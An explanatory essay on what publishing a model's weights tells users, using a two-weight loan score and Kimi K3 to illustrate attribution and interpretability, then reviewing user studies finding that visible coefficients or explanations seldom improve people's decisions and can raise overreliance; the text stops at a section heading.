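# What showing a model's weights tells its users, and why engineers struggle to trace predictions to single weights

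## What are a model's weights, and what does it mean to show them?

A machine-learning model is a program that turns an input, such as a loan application or a sentence, into an output, such as a credit score or the next word. It does this by arithmetic, using numbers that are mostly learned from data rather than set by a programmer. These learned numbers are the model's weights, which engineers also call parameters. The simplest models have two or three weights, while the language models behind today's chatbots have billions or trillions.

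People who worry about automated decisions often ask for transparency. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, call it the most widely cited principle in AI ethics, but say there is little agreement about what it means or for whom. One natural reading is that a model's owner should show what is inside it. That is mostly weights, so the value of this kind of openness depends on what a person can do with them.

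### A score with two weights

Suppose that a lender scores applicants on two facts: yearly income, in tens of thousands of dollars, and the number of payments missed in the past year. Each fact is an input feature, meaning a measured property that goes into the model. The formula is

score = 2 × income − 3 × missed payments

and its weights are 2 and −3. A model like this one, which only multiplies and adds, is a linear model, and its weights also go by the name of coefficients. An applicant who earns $40,000 and has missed one payment gets 2 × 4 − 3 × 1 = 8 − 3 = 5.

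Anyone can work out where that 5 came from, since income added 8 and the missed payment took away 3. Researchers use the word attribution for dividing responsibility for an output among weights, inputs or other parts of a model. In a linear model the attribution is exact, because each feature contributes its weight times its value and the contributions sum to the score. The weights also show how different inputs would have changed the score. For every applicant, one fewer missed payment raises the score by 3, and an extra $10,000 of annual income raises it by 2.

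Even here a reader can misread the weights, because their size depends on the unit of measurement. If the lender records income in thousands of dollars, the weight becomes 0.2 and every score stays the same, but someone who compares 0.2 with −3 may conclude that income hardly matters. The reader also can't tell from the two weights whether the score is any good, because that depends on how many applicants with a score of 5 went on to repay.

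The lender could have picked the weights 2 and −3 by hand, but in machine learning a procedure called training finds them. An engineer chooses the form of the sum, collects past loans whose outcomes are known, and starts from arbitrary weights. The procedure then compares the model's score for each loan with the score it should have given, based on the outcome, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose the weights have reached 2 and −3, and the applicant above, who scored 5, should have scored 4. The error is 1. A common rule changes each weight by the error times the weight's input times a small step size. With a step size of 0.01, the income weight falls by 0.01 × 1 × 4 = 0.04, to 1.96, and the weight on missed payments falls by 0.01 × 1 × 1 = 0.01, to −3.01. The same applicant now scores 7.84 − 3.01 = 4.83, which is closer to 4. After many rounds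 over many loans, the weights stop changing much.

Nobody in this process decides that a missed payment should subtract three points. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, makes the general point that people specify how a model learns, but not what it learns. This hardly matters with two weights, since the lender can read them afterwards and object to them.

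### From one sum to a neural network

A neural network consists of many units, or neurons, each of which computes such a weighted sum of its inputs and then applies a simple nonlinear step, such as replacing any negative result with zero. A unit with the loan weights would produce 5 for the applicant above. For someone who earns $10,000 and has missed two payments, the sum is 2 − 6 = −4, so the unit produces 0. A unit's output for a particular input is called its activation. Activations vary from applicant to applicant, but the weights stay fixed once training ends.

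The units are arranged in layers. The first layer takes the input features, each later layer takes the activations of the one before it, and the last layer produces the output. Without the nonlinear step, the whole network would reduce to a single formula like the lender's, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. The nonlinear step lets a network capture far more complicated relations, but its output can no longer be divided among the weights as the loan score can.

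A language model's input is text, which the program cuts into short pieces and converts into numbers. Its output is a score for each piece that might come next. Such models are very large. In July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released the weights of its language model Kimi K3. The accompanying model card, a short description also titled *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters in 93 layers. Looking at them all, at one weight per second without a break, would take almost 89,000 years.

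Only 104 billion of those parameters, less than 4%, take part in processing any one piece of text. Nearly every layer contains 896 blocks of weights, which engineers call experts, and a routing step selects 16 of them for each piece. Anyone tracing an answer to the weights that produced it therefore has to follow a set that changes from piece to piece.

Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, called Kimi K3 the largest model with published weights to date in *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). The autumn 2026 models in Sebastian Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* range from 1.73 billion parameters to 2.8 trillion, the size of Kimi K3. The sizes of the leading closed models are harder to establish because, as Smith and colleagues note, many companies do not disclose even how large their models are.

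Engineers can read any of a model's weights off a disk, but they lack an account of what those numbers do. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes how training usually produces a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher. Each neuron connects to thousands of others, and most neurons seem to perform many distinct functions. Methods for working out why a model produced a given output are called interpretability. Barez and colleagues describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow.

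### Four kinds of transparency

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, object to treating an algorithm as either disclosed or secret, as legal debates often do. A decision system has source code, training data, input variables, weights and an objective, and its owner can release any of these without the others. People commonly treat four different acts as transparency about a model, and the loan example shows how they differ.

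| What the lender does | What the applicant gets | What the applicant still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes the code | The program that multiplies, adds and compares the score with a cut-off | The values 2 and −3, if the program loads them from a separate file |
| Publishes the weights | A file that contains 2 and −3 | Which number belongs to which feature, unless the code or a label comes with it |
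| Displays the coefficients beside the prediction | A screen with income 4 × 2, missed payments 1 × −3, score 5 | Whether a score of 5 is a good guide to repayment |
| Explains the decision in words | A sentence such as "one missed payment cost you three points" | Whether the sentence matches the calculation |

The differences are slight for a model this small, and an applicant with any two of the four could work out most of the rest. The differences become large as models grow. Moonshot has published all of Kimi K3's weights, and developers anywhere may download, run and adapt the model. The launch announcement, also titled *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends running it on a cluster of 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips used for AI models. A developer with such a cluster can test the model on any input and record every activation, but neither the test results nor the records are in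 themselves a reason for any single answer.

The developer also cannot rebuild the model from what Moonshot released. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, asks for an account of a model's training data. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, covers 16 notable open releases and reports that none includes this account. Mozilla therefore distinguishes "open weights" from "open source". The missing data matters to anyone who wants to know why a weight has its value, because the value came from the data.

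Displaying coefficients has the opposite limitation, in that it suits only small models. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of data provenance and transparency in language models, distinguishes a passive property of some models, that a person can understand their structure and parameters directly, from an active process, often carried out after the fact, that produces understandable reasons for what an opaque model does. Its examples of models with the passive property include small decision trees and linear models with few nonzero coefficients. The coefficients on the lender's screen are the calculation itself, while a sentence about the calculation is produced separately and can be false. An applicant who has the weights can catch a false sentence with quick arithmetic, but no such quick check exists for a sentence about Kimi K3.

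### Who wants to see what

At least four groups of people might ask to look inside a model, each for a different reason. Lay users, such as loan officers, use the model's output to make decisions but have no technical training. They need to know whether to follow a particular prediction. People affected by a decision, such as loan applicants, want to know why the lender refused them and what they could change or contest. Auditors look for errors across thousands of cases, and engineers want to find and repair faults.

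Weights can be useful to the people affected. An applicant who learns that each missed payment lowers their score by three points has a reason to pay on time, which the lender should welcome. Knowing the weights might also help someone look richer on paper than they are. Lawyers call this gaming, and companies often cite it as a reason for secrecy. Cofone and Strandburg think this excuse is too easy to make. Nobody can game a trait they cannot change, and a company that cites gaming or trade secrecy may be hiding a poor or biased system.

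They would start with what they call an error profile, which shows how often the system wrongly approves and wrongly refuses, both for the whole population and for each significant group within it. A lender could publish these rates without revealing either weight, and the public would learn whether the score works and for whom, which the weights 2 and −3 don't show. They think auditors need more, including the code, the data and the implementation details, to reproduce the results. They are making a legal argument about what disclosure should look like, not testing how people use it, but their argument suggests that the most informative disclosure for the general public may include no weights.

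What people say they want is consistent with this. Between October 2025 and April 2026, Smith and colleagues surveyed 250 ordinary users of generative AI, 94 people who build AI products and 56 who work on AI policy. All three groups said accuracy and privacy mattered most when using these tools. Builders were significantly more likely than ordinary users to care about understanding how the tool works. When ordinary users were asked to pick the three most useful features from a list for a low-stakes task, 72% included sources. Only 28% of ordinary users said that current transparency practices reflect their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers. Part of the problem is that the existing documents do not reach ordinary users. Among them, 29% knew of or had used system cards, the reports in which companies describe a model's tests and risks, compared with 73%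 of builders.

The survey is limited as evidence about weights. Respondents rated the importance of 13 features, including plain-language explanations, confidence indicators and independent audits, but not the weights themselves. The survey did not treat auditors or people affected by decisions as separate groups. And respondents reported what they would like, which is a poor guide to what would help them.

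Engineers also disagree about what transparency is for. *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026), a study of early adopters who build systems out of several language models, records at least three purposes. One participant wanted open models and open code so that others could reproduce the work. Participants in jobs with heavy compliance duties wanted material for audits, such as a list of uses for which a model is known to work badly. Several others saw transparency mainly as a way to win users' trust. That last aim calls for caution, because a display can raise trust in a model without helping anyone notice when the model is wrong.

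How much any of these groups would gain from the weights depends on whether people who see them make better decisions than people who see only the prediction, and whether anyone, including the engineers who trained the model, can say what a given weight does. Every weight in the lender's formula has a plain meaning, but a loan officer who sees the formula may not judge applicants any better.

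## Do people decide better when they can see a model's coefficients?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018; final version 2021) examined this question in four experiments with 3,800 people. Before collecting data for each experiment, the researchers pre-registered their hypotheses so that they could not pick out a convenient result afterwards. They expected people who saw a simple model's coefficients to follow its predictions more closely when doing so was wise. They also expected, but did not pre-register, that these people would be better at catching the model's mistakes. The experiments did not support the first expectation, and in three of the four, people who saw the coefficients were worse at correcting a large mistake by the model.

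### Same predictions, different displays

Participants estimated the sale prices of flats on the Upper West Side of New York with a model's help. They saw eight input features for every flat: bedrooms, bathrooms, total rooms, floor area, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. The model was linear, like the lender's score. Its simpler version used two of the eight features:

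price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

For a flat with one bathroom and 925 square feet, this gives 350,000 + 925,000 − 260,000 = $1,015,000. The screen showed predictions to the nearest $100,000, so participants saw $1.0 million. The flat had sold for $925,000.

The other version of the model used all eight features, keeping the three numbers above and adding a coefficient for each of the remaining six. Each version explained 82% of the variation in sale prices. For the main comparisons, the researchers chose flats for which both versions gave the same rounded prediction.

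They then randomly assigned people to one of four displays. Each display showed either the two-feature or the eight-feature model, and the model was either clear, with its coefficients on the screen, or a black box, with only its predictions. All four groups had the same facts about the same flats and the same advice, so any difference in their behaviour had to come from the display. A fifth group worked without a model.

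For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 1,250 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The participants practised on ten flats and learned the true price after each estimate. Then they worked through twelve new flats without this feedback. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price.

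Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues calculated three measures from these answers. Simulation error is the difference between a person's guess of the model's prediction and the actual prediction. Deviation is the difference between the prediction and the person's own estimate of the price. Prediction error is the difference between that estimate and the true price. Suppose someone guesses that the model will put the 925-square-foot flat at $1.1 million, sees that it predicts $1.0 million, and then estimates the price at $950,000. The simulation error is $100,000, the deviation is $50,000 and the prediction error is $25,000.

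### Easier to simulate, but no more useful

The averages for the first ten test flats, all with ordinary layouts, were as follows.

| Display | Simulation error | Deviation from the model | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, two features | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Clear, eight features | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Black box, two features | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
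| Black box, eight features | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

People who saw the clear two-feature model could simulate it much better than the others (p < 0.001, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur less than 0.1% of the time if the display made no difference). Two coefficients are few enough to remember and apply, but eight seem to have been too many, since people who saw all eight made larger simulation errors than people who saw none. The researchers had not planned this last comparison and warned in the preprint that its result could be due to chance.

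Being able to simulate the model did not lead people to follow it more closely. The registered comparison was between the clear two-feature model and the eight-feature black box, the displays that should have differed most. People's predictions deviated from the model's by an average of $155,000 with the clear model and $151,000 with the black box, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.5). The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of $50,000, so it could have missed a small benefit, but the gap it found was only about $4,000 and favored the black box.

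People who saw the clear two-feature model rated their confidence in its predictions a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale than those who saw the eight-feature black box. Their estimates did not reflect this confidence, and the difference did not recur in the second experiment.

People would have estimated prices more accurately if they had followed the model more closely. The rounded predictions shown on the screen missed the true prices of these ten flats by about $165,000 on average, calculated from the prices the researchers list. People with a model missed by $232,000 to $248,000, and people without one by $331,000. The model therefore helped a great deal, but every group that had one lost part of the benefit by adjusting the model's predictions, including those who could see the coefficients.

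### The flat with three bathrooms

A person who overrides a good model too often might still be useful if they catch its occasional blunders. The researchers tested this with two of the flats, which they always showed last because earlier research had found that people trust a model less after seeing it make a mistake.

Flat 12 was an invention, with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-feature model prices it like this:

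- three bathrooms: 3 × $350,000 = $1,050,000
- floor area: 726 × $1,000 = $726,000
- fixed adjustment: −$260,000
- total: $1,516,000, which the screen showed as $1.5 million

The formula would price the same flat at $816,000 if it had one bathroom. It adds $700,000 for two more, even though they take up space in a small one-bedroom flat. Nobody ever sold flat 12, so it has no true price, but the researchers were confident that $1.5 million was too high. Three other one-bedroom flats in the study support their view. Those flats measured 750 to 788 square feet, had one or two bathrooms, and had sold for $649,000, $849,000 and $1.17 million.

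The average estimates of the four groups with a model ranged from $1.25 million to $1.48 million. All were higher than the average in the group without a model, so the bad prediction had raised people's estimates. Those who saw a clear model stayed closer to the bad prediction than those who saw a black box (p = 0.003), even though the coefficient that caused the mistake was on their screen. The researchers had expected the opposite.

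Flat 11 was a real one-bedroom, two-bathroom flat of 750 square feet. The two-feature model predicted a price of $1.19 million, but the flat had sold for $649,000. The four groups did not differ significantly in how far they deviated from the model, yet people who saw a clear model made larger prediction errors than those who saw a black box (p < 0.001). This may be because deviation ignores direction. A guess $100,000 above an inflated prediction deviates as much as one $100,000 below it, but is further from the sale price.

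New York prices are unusual, so people from elsewhere may have had little idea what a flat there should cost. In the second experiment, the researchers divided the prices and maintenance fees by ten to bring them close to typical American levels, and recruited 750 new people. The clear two-feature model was again the easiest to simulate, and people again followed it no more closely than the eight-feature black box (p = 0.626). On flat 12, people with a clear model again stayed closer to the inflated prediction (p < 0.001). The researchers had registered that outcome in advance, so it is stronger evidence than the unexpected result in the first experiment.

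### How far does advice move people?

Deviation has another weakness as a measure of how much people rely on a model. Suppose the model predicts $1.2 million and two people both settle on $1.1 million. One thought $900,000 before seeing the prediction, and the other already thought $1.1 million. Both deviate from the prediction by $100,000, but only the first person moved toward it after seeing it.

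The third experiment, with 1,000 new people, used a measure that tells these two apart. Researchers who study advice call it weight of advice, and it has nothing to do with a model's weights. If u1 is a person's first estimate, m is the model's prediction and u2 is the final estimate, then

weight of advice = |u2 − u1| / |m − u1|

The first person scores |1.1 − 0.9| / |1.2 − 0.9| = 0.2 / 0.3, or about 0.67, having moved two-thirds of the way to the model's prediction. The second scores 0 / 0.1 = 0. Someone who adopts the prediction outright scores 1. The measure is undefined when the first estimate already equals the prediction, so the researchers left those cases out.

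Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had to change their procedure to collect first estimates, and a small pilot study showed that the timing mattered. In the pilot, people estimated a flat's price, saw the model and its prediction, and revised their estimate before moving on to the next flat. Those with the clear two-feature model soon began to give first estimates close to predictions they had not yet seen. The researchers suspect that people had learned the model's coefficients, $350,000 and $1,000, from earlier flats and were applying them to new ones. They call this a potential benefit of simple, transparent models, but it would have spoiled the comparison. In the main experiment, people therefore estimated all twelve prices before hearing about any model.

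The average weight of advice was 0.64 for the clear two-feature model and 0.60 for the eight-feature black box. This difference, the registered comparison, was not significant (p = 0.205). Labeling the eight-feature black box "Human Expert" for another group made no significant difference either.

The registered comparison, however, does not show the overall effect of transparency. The average was 0.64 for both clear models, but 0.55 and 0.60 for the two black boxes (p = 0.001 for the overall effect, from the study's appendix). In this experiment, then, people moved further towards a model when they could see its coefficients, which was the right thing to do on ordinary flats. In the first experiment, the same kind of comparison, using deviation, went the other way, and people who saw a clear model strayed slightly further from it (p = 0.016). Seeing coefficients may affect how closely people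 follow good advice, but the effect is small and seems to depend on the procedure.

People who saw a clear model were no longer worse than people who saw a black box at correcting the predictions for the odd flats, flat 12 (p = 0.847) and flat 11 (p = 0.337).

### Overload, anchoring and a warning

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues proposed two causes, which could work together, to explain why the gap had appeared twice and then vanished. One is information overload, since a screen full of coefficients may distract people from the flat's details, so that they fail to notice it has more bathrooms than bedrooms. In the third experiment, everyone priced each flat before any coefficients appeared, which gave them a better chance of noticing.

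The other is anchoring, the tendency to keep an estimate close to a number already in view. In the first two experiments, people gave their own estimate while their guess of the model's prediction was still on the screen. Those with the clear two-feature model could work out that it would predict about $1.5 million for flat 12, so they started from a high number. Those with a black box tended to guess lower, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the strange layout. That assumption was wrong, but it gave them a more sensible starting number. In the third experiment, the number on the screen was the person's own first estimate, which the model could not have influenced.

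The fourth experiment tested this account with 800 new people. It used only the two-feature model, which was clear for half of the participants and a black box for the rest. Participants did not have to guess the model's prediction, so no such guess could act as an anchor. For the odd flats only, half of the people in each group also saw a red warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and that they should take this into account.

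The two odd flats were the old flat 12 and an even stranger one, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 350 square feet. The formula gives 1,050,000 + 350,000 − 260,000 = $1,140,000 for the second. The average estimates were as follows:

| Flat | Model's prediction | Clear, no warning | Black box, no warning | Clear, warning | Black box, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet | $1.52 million | $1.43 million | $1.32 million | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
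| 350 square feet | $1.14 million | $1.03 million | $0.92 million | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

Without the warning, people who saw the coefficients stayed about $110,000 closer to the inflated prediction on both flats than people who did not (p < 0.001 for each). With the warning, the gap disappeared on the larger flat (p = 0.996). On the smaller flat, a gap of $50,000 remained, but it was not significant (p = 0.101). The warning lowered estimates in all groups, but it most helped those who saw the coefficients.

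The gap returned when nobody had made a guess, so anchoring on a guess cannot be the whole explanation, though it may have added to the gap in the first two experiments. The effect of the warning fits overload, because a red message makes people look at the detail that overload would make them miss. A pattern that the researchers noticed afterwards in the first two experiments also fits overload. People with the clear eight-feature model, which had the most crowded screen, were the worst at simulating the model, strayed furthest from its good predictions and made the largest prediction errors. The differences in prediction error were small, at most $16,000 on flats with an average price of $1.2 million.

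Overload may not fully explain these results. If coefficients hide a flat's oddities by crowding the screen, eight should hide more than two, but in the first experiment the number of features made no significant difference to how people treated flat 12 (p = 0.29). Some people may also have noticed the three bathrooms but accepted the price because the formula on the screen seemed to justify it, until the warning prompted them to think again. The experiments cannot distinguish these people from those who overlooked the bathrooms. The researchers acknowledge that they did not interview participants or ask them to think aloud, and that a corrected estimate does not show that a person understood why the model was wrong.

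Based on these results, the researchers suggest that designers warn users about unusual cases, ask them for their own estimate before showing the model, and keep the coefficients hidden until someone asks for them. The experiments tested the warning under easy conditions, since the researchers had created the unusual flats themselves and knew where to put it. A real system would need to detect unusual cases, such as with a second model trained to do so, and that model would also make mistakes.

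### Why an extra room lowers the price

The eight-feature model has a negative coefficient for total rooms, which looks wrong. The predictions that the researchers list for each flat imply that it is −$25,000 per room, alongside +$90,000 per bedroom. Taken at face value, the negative coefficient means that buyers pay less for a flat with more rooms.

The flats' sale prices suggest the reverse. Of the ten ordinary flats in the test, the six with at least four and a half rooms sold for an average of about $1.63 million, while the four with three rooms or fewer averaged about $700,000.

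The coefficient and the averages are both correct because they measure different things. The averages compare small flats with large ones, which differ in floor area, bedrooms and bathrooms as well as in total rooms. The researchers fitted the model with scikit-learn, a software library whose documentation explains that a coefficient describes the relation between one feature and the outcome when all the other features stay the same. If two flats each have 1,000 square feet, two bedrooms and one bathroom, but one has four rooms in total and the other has five, the model predicts a price $25,000 lower for the five-room flat, which has the same space divided into smaller rooms. If the extra room is a bedroom, the model adds $90,000 for the bedroom and subtracts $25,000 for the additional room, so the predicted price rises by $65,000.

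The coefficient for rooms is negative because the inputs are correlated: larger flats tend to have more rooms and more bathrooms. When several features carry much the same information, training can split their combined effect among the coefficients in ways that look strange when each is read alone. Here the researchers fixed the coefficients for bathrooms and floor area first, then fitted the other six to whatever those two left unexplained. The coefficient for rooms is therefore a correction to a price that already includes most of the value of a flat's size.

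A coefficient can even change sign when other variables are added to the model or removed from it. The tutorial *Interpreting Regression Equations* describes a model of house prices in which the coefficient for bedrooms is negative. When the model is refitted to the same sales without total floor area and the number of bathrooms, the coefficient becomes positive, because the number of bedrooms now stands in for the size of the house.

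The lender's weights could mislead readers who overlooked the units, but readers can misunderstand the room coefficient even when they know its units. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that some participants may have found the coefficient confusing or thought it was an error, and may have followed the eight-feature model less closely as a result. Participants who saw the clear eight-feature model did deviate most from its predictions, but they also had the most arithmetic to do, and the experiments did not separate these two possible causes.

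### What the experiments leave open

All four experiments used a linear model, one task and lay participants, and the researchers say that results might differ with other models, other tasks or expert users. Later user studies have produced mixed findings. The sessions were also short, and someone who works with a model every day may learn where it goes wrong, as the pilot study hints. Participants received a fixed fee, so they earned nothing extra for careful estimates.

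Everyone could see all eight features of each flat, but the model in the two-feature display used only two. People with this display may have adjusted its predictions because they thought it left out something important. The researchers suggest that people might have treated the model differently had they known that the other six features would not make it more accurate.

The finding about mistakes is less general than the number of participants suggests, because it comes from only three unusual flats, two of them invented. In all three, the model's prediction is wrong because it adds too much for bathrooms. Other kinds of mistake might be easier to catch when the coefficients are visible. For example, if a model added $200,000 for a flat's distance from a school, someone who could see the coefficients might notice the absurd one immediately, while someone who couldn't would see only a price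 that was somewhat too high.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues still give several reasons to prefer clear models with few features. Policymakers may want to check that a model used in court does not rely on race or a stand-in for it. Some workers need a rule they can apply in their heads, and the clear two-feature model was the easiest to simulate. People may also be more willing to use a simple model, and in these experiments using any of the models was much better than using none.

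The researchers' other reason comes from their own work on the study. They needed flats that the model would misprice badly, and they worked out how to create them by reading its coefficients. A formula that adds $350,000 for every bathroom, whatever the size of the flat, will overprice a small flat with three bathrooms. With a black box, they would have had to find such a case by trial and error. Participants with a clear display saw the same $350,000 figure, but their task was to price one flat after another, not to look for a flat that the formula would misprice.

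## Do other tasks and other displays give the same result?

In the flat-price experiments, seeing two coefficients made a model easier to simulate but did not make people's estimates more accurate. Other researchers have run similar comparisons with essay grades, university admissions, medical diagnoses, logic puzzles and chatbots. Most also found that people who see more of a model often understand it better but seldom make better decisions. The exceptions were mostly cases where the display gave people something they could check for themselves.

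The studies are hard to compare because they measure different things. Some researchers ask people how much they trust a system, others quiz them on how it works, and only some count right and wrong decisions.

### Trust depends on what people expected

In *How Much Information?* (2016), Kizilcec tested how much to reveal about a grading algorithm. Students on an online course graded one another's essays, and the algorithm corrected these grades for harsh, lenient and careless graders. Kizilcec randomly assigned 103 students to three groups. The first group saw the final grade and a sentence attributing it to their peers. The second also read a short account of the correction. The third read the same account and saw each peer's original grade and how the algorithm had adjusted it. The students then rated how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they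 trusted their peers. Kizilcec averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6.

| What students saw | Trust when the grade was about as expected | Trust when it was lower than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 4.18 | 3.02 |
| Grade and procedure | 3.70 | 3.72 |
| Grade, procedure and the underlying numbers | 3.89 | 2.77 |

Overall, the amount of information made no significant difference to trust (p = 0.42), but it did affect students who had expected a better grade. When given an account of the procedure, they trusted the system about as much as other students did, but when they were also shown the underlying numbers, they again trusted it less. Kizilcec suggests that the numbers either confused people or drew their attention back to the disappointing result. Students who saw the numbers also reported understanding the system less well than those who had read only the account.

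Each cell of the table is based on fewer than 40 students. The account given to them also included a reassuring statement that the algorithm corrected for bias, which could raise trust whether or not it was true. Kizilcec did not measure whether the disappointed students were right to trust their grades.

In a later study, *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) came closer to showing people a model's weights. They used a linear model that rates the mood of a piece of writing from 0 to 100, with a learned weight for each of 600 words. Some participants saw only a dial with the overall rating. Others also saw each word they typed light up in a colour between green and red, based on its weight.

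The researchers first watched 12 students use the program and think aloud. The colours helped several of them see that it judged one word at a time, but they unsettled a student who had already formed a different idea of how it worked, and whose remark gave the paper its title. In the second study, 41 people recruited online wrote about an emotional experience and then rated the program's accuracy on a seven-point scale. Springer and Whittaker also recorded how many points separated each person's own rating of the writing's mood from the program's. If v is that gap, their regression gives

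- dial only: perceived accuracy = 6.99 − 1.74v
- dial and coloured words: perceived accuracy = 5.59 − 0.68v

The two lines cross at a gap of about 1.3 points. The colours lowered perceived accuracy by 1.4 points when the dial matched a person's own view exactly, and raised it by about 1.8 points when the dial was three points off.

People who had been satisfied with the dial lost confidence because they could now see the program's mistakes. One had written "I was not thrilled", and the program had counted "thrilled" as very positive. Unlike many of the people who priced flats, these users readily noticed a mistake whose cause was on the screen. They knew how they had felt, and each colour appeared on the word it concerned. Their lower opinion was reasonable, since the program missed people's own mood ratings by about 16 points out of 100 on average. The higher opinion among people whose dial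 was badly wrong is harder to justify, because seeing how the program worked reassured them without making its answer any better.

### Understanding improves, but people read too much into displays

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, measured understanding and trust separately. Their linear model sorted applicants to a master's programme into four categories, from strong reject to strong accept, using 15 attributes such as test scores. They randomly assigned 199 people to five groups. One group saw only a list of the attributes, and the other four saw applicants and the model's decisions about them. Two of these four groups saw a clear model, with a bar showing how the weighted attributes added up to the decision, and the other two saw a black box. One display of each kind was interactive, letting people change an applicant's attributes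 and see how the decision changed, and the other was static, with only fixed examples.

Everyone then answered 12 questions about how the model would behave. In some questions, the researchers hid the names of attributes so that people couldn't assume, for example, that better grades always help. The group with only the list averaged 4.6 correct answers. With a static display, the averages were 5.2 for the black box and 6.0 for the clear model. With an interactive display, they were 6.9 and 7.5. People therefore learned more from experimenting with the model than from seeing how it added up, though experimenting took them almost five minutes longer.

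Cheng and colleagues estimated the benefit of a clear model at 1.1 questions (p < 0.01). That is probably too high, because their regression table implies that the baseline combined the static black-box group with the group that saw only the list. The group averages differ by 0.8 questions for static displays and 0.6 for interactive ones. With about 40 people in each group, neither difference would be significant on its own.

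People who saw the clear model did not feel they understood it better, and none of the displays changed how much people trusted the model. Some participants objected to a machine making admissions decisions at all, and explaining its calculations better does not address that objection.

People can also learn something true from a display and then infer something false. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues tested 200 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Each participant saw four explanations of models that estimated a patient's risk of disease. One ranked the input features by overall importance, one charted how the prediction changed as two features varied, one described a change in the patient's data that would reverse the prediction, and one showed the structure of the model itself. For each explanation, participants judged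 one statement about information it contained and one about information it left out.

When asked about information the explanation contained, 85% of participants answered correctly for the chart, 68% for the ranking, 53% for the reversing change and 50% for the model's structure. They did much worse when asked about what was missing. For the reversing change, 39% recognised the limits, and significantly fewer did so for each of the other three explanations. Participants who overlooked a limit were more confident than those who noticed it.

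For example, suppose the lender from earlier announces that missed payments matter more than income in its model overall. An applicant may conclude that missed payments explain her own refusal, even if she has never missed one and the lender turned her down for low income.

Xuan and colleagues conclude that easily understood explanations are also easy to over-interpret, but their evidence is mixed. The model's structure was among the hardest explanations to understand, yet participants were not significantly better at recognising its limits than the limits of the chart or the ranking.

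### Explanations can strengthen bad advice

Misplaced confidence in a model does the most harm when the model is wrong. Overreliance means following a model's wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting its correct advice. A display that makes people more willing to agree with a model can reduce underreliance but increase overreliance, leaving overall accuracy about the same.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, found this pattern among 95 people, 47 trained tutors and 48 recruited online, who judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 gave them verdicts, 80% of which were correct, and in some rounds added written reasons, highlighted phrases or both. Neither addition had a significant effect on participants' accuracy. Tutors were right 70.3% of the time with the verdict alone and 72.6% with written reasons as well. Online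 participants were right 74.2% and 74.8% of the time, respectively.

The written reasons added four to five seconds to a judgement that had taken six or seven. They also increased overreliance (p = 0.004). When GPT-4's verdict was wrong, tutors were also wrong in 66% of cases if they saw the verdict alone and in 75% if they also saw a reason. Among online participants, the figure rose from 76% to 80%. These percentages exaggerate GPT-4's influence, because people who saw no verdict got more than half of this kind of case wrong. They are also based on only four wrong verdicts per round.

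An explanation usually appears together with a prediction, so it is hard to tell which one changed someone's mind. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the two by showing the prediction first. They gave 27 master's students visual puzzles in which one panel of a pattern was missing, and paid them for every correct choice. The students answered alone, then saw an AI model's answer and could change their own, then saw an explanation and could change their answer again. The explanation was either a few lines written by the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap of the parts of the images that most affected another model's output.

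| Stage | Correct answers | Confidence, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Student alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Students became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but they became more confident only after seeing its explanation, which did not improve their accuracy. The explanations also didn't help them catch the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, students chose the right panel in 33.7% of cases both before and after seeing the explanation.

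A study of 27 people could easily miss a modest benefit, but a second study, by Cohen and colleagues, found no clear benefit among 100 students either. Students without help solved 24.6% of the puzzles. Those who saw an AI's answer solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, and their scores did not differ significantly whether the answer appeared alone or with a written explanation, a heatmap, or the probability of each option.

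Participants in the flat-price experiments earned nothing extra for careful estimates, so people might catch more mistakes if they had more to lose. Cohen and colleagues paid for correct answers, but their students still gained nothing from explanations of the puzzles. Johnson (2026) varied the stakes directly in *Raising the Stakes*, where 52 people diagnosed an invented disease in pictures of creatures made of blocks, with advice from a model that was right in 28 of 40 cases. The disease was life-threatening for some participants, who could lose a £4.50 bonus, and mild for the others, whose bonus was £1.50. The high-stakes group thought for longer but was no more accurate, and it followed wrong advice more often.

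Johnson showed no explanations, so the experiment is about overreliance in general rather than any display. The two groups also rated the diagnosis as almost equally important, which suggests that the stakes felt less different than Johnson intended.

### People with a model often do worse than the model alone

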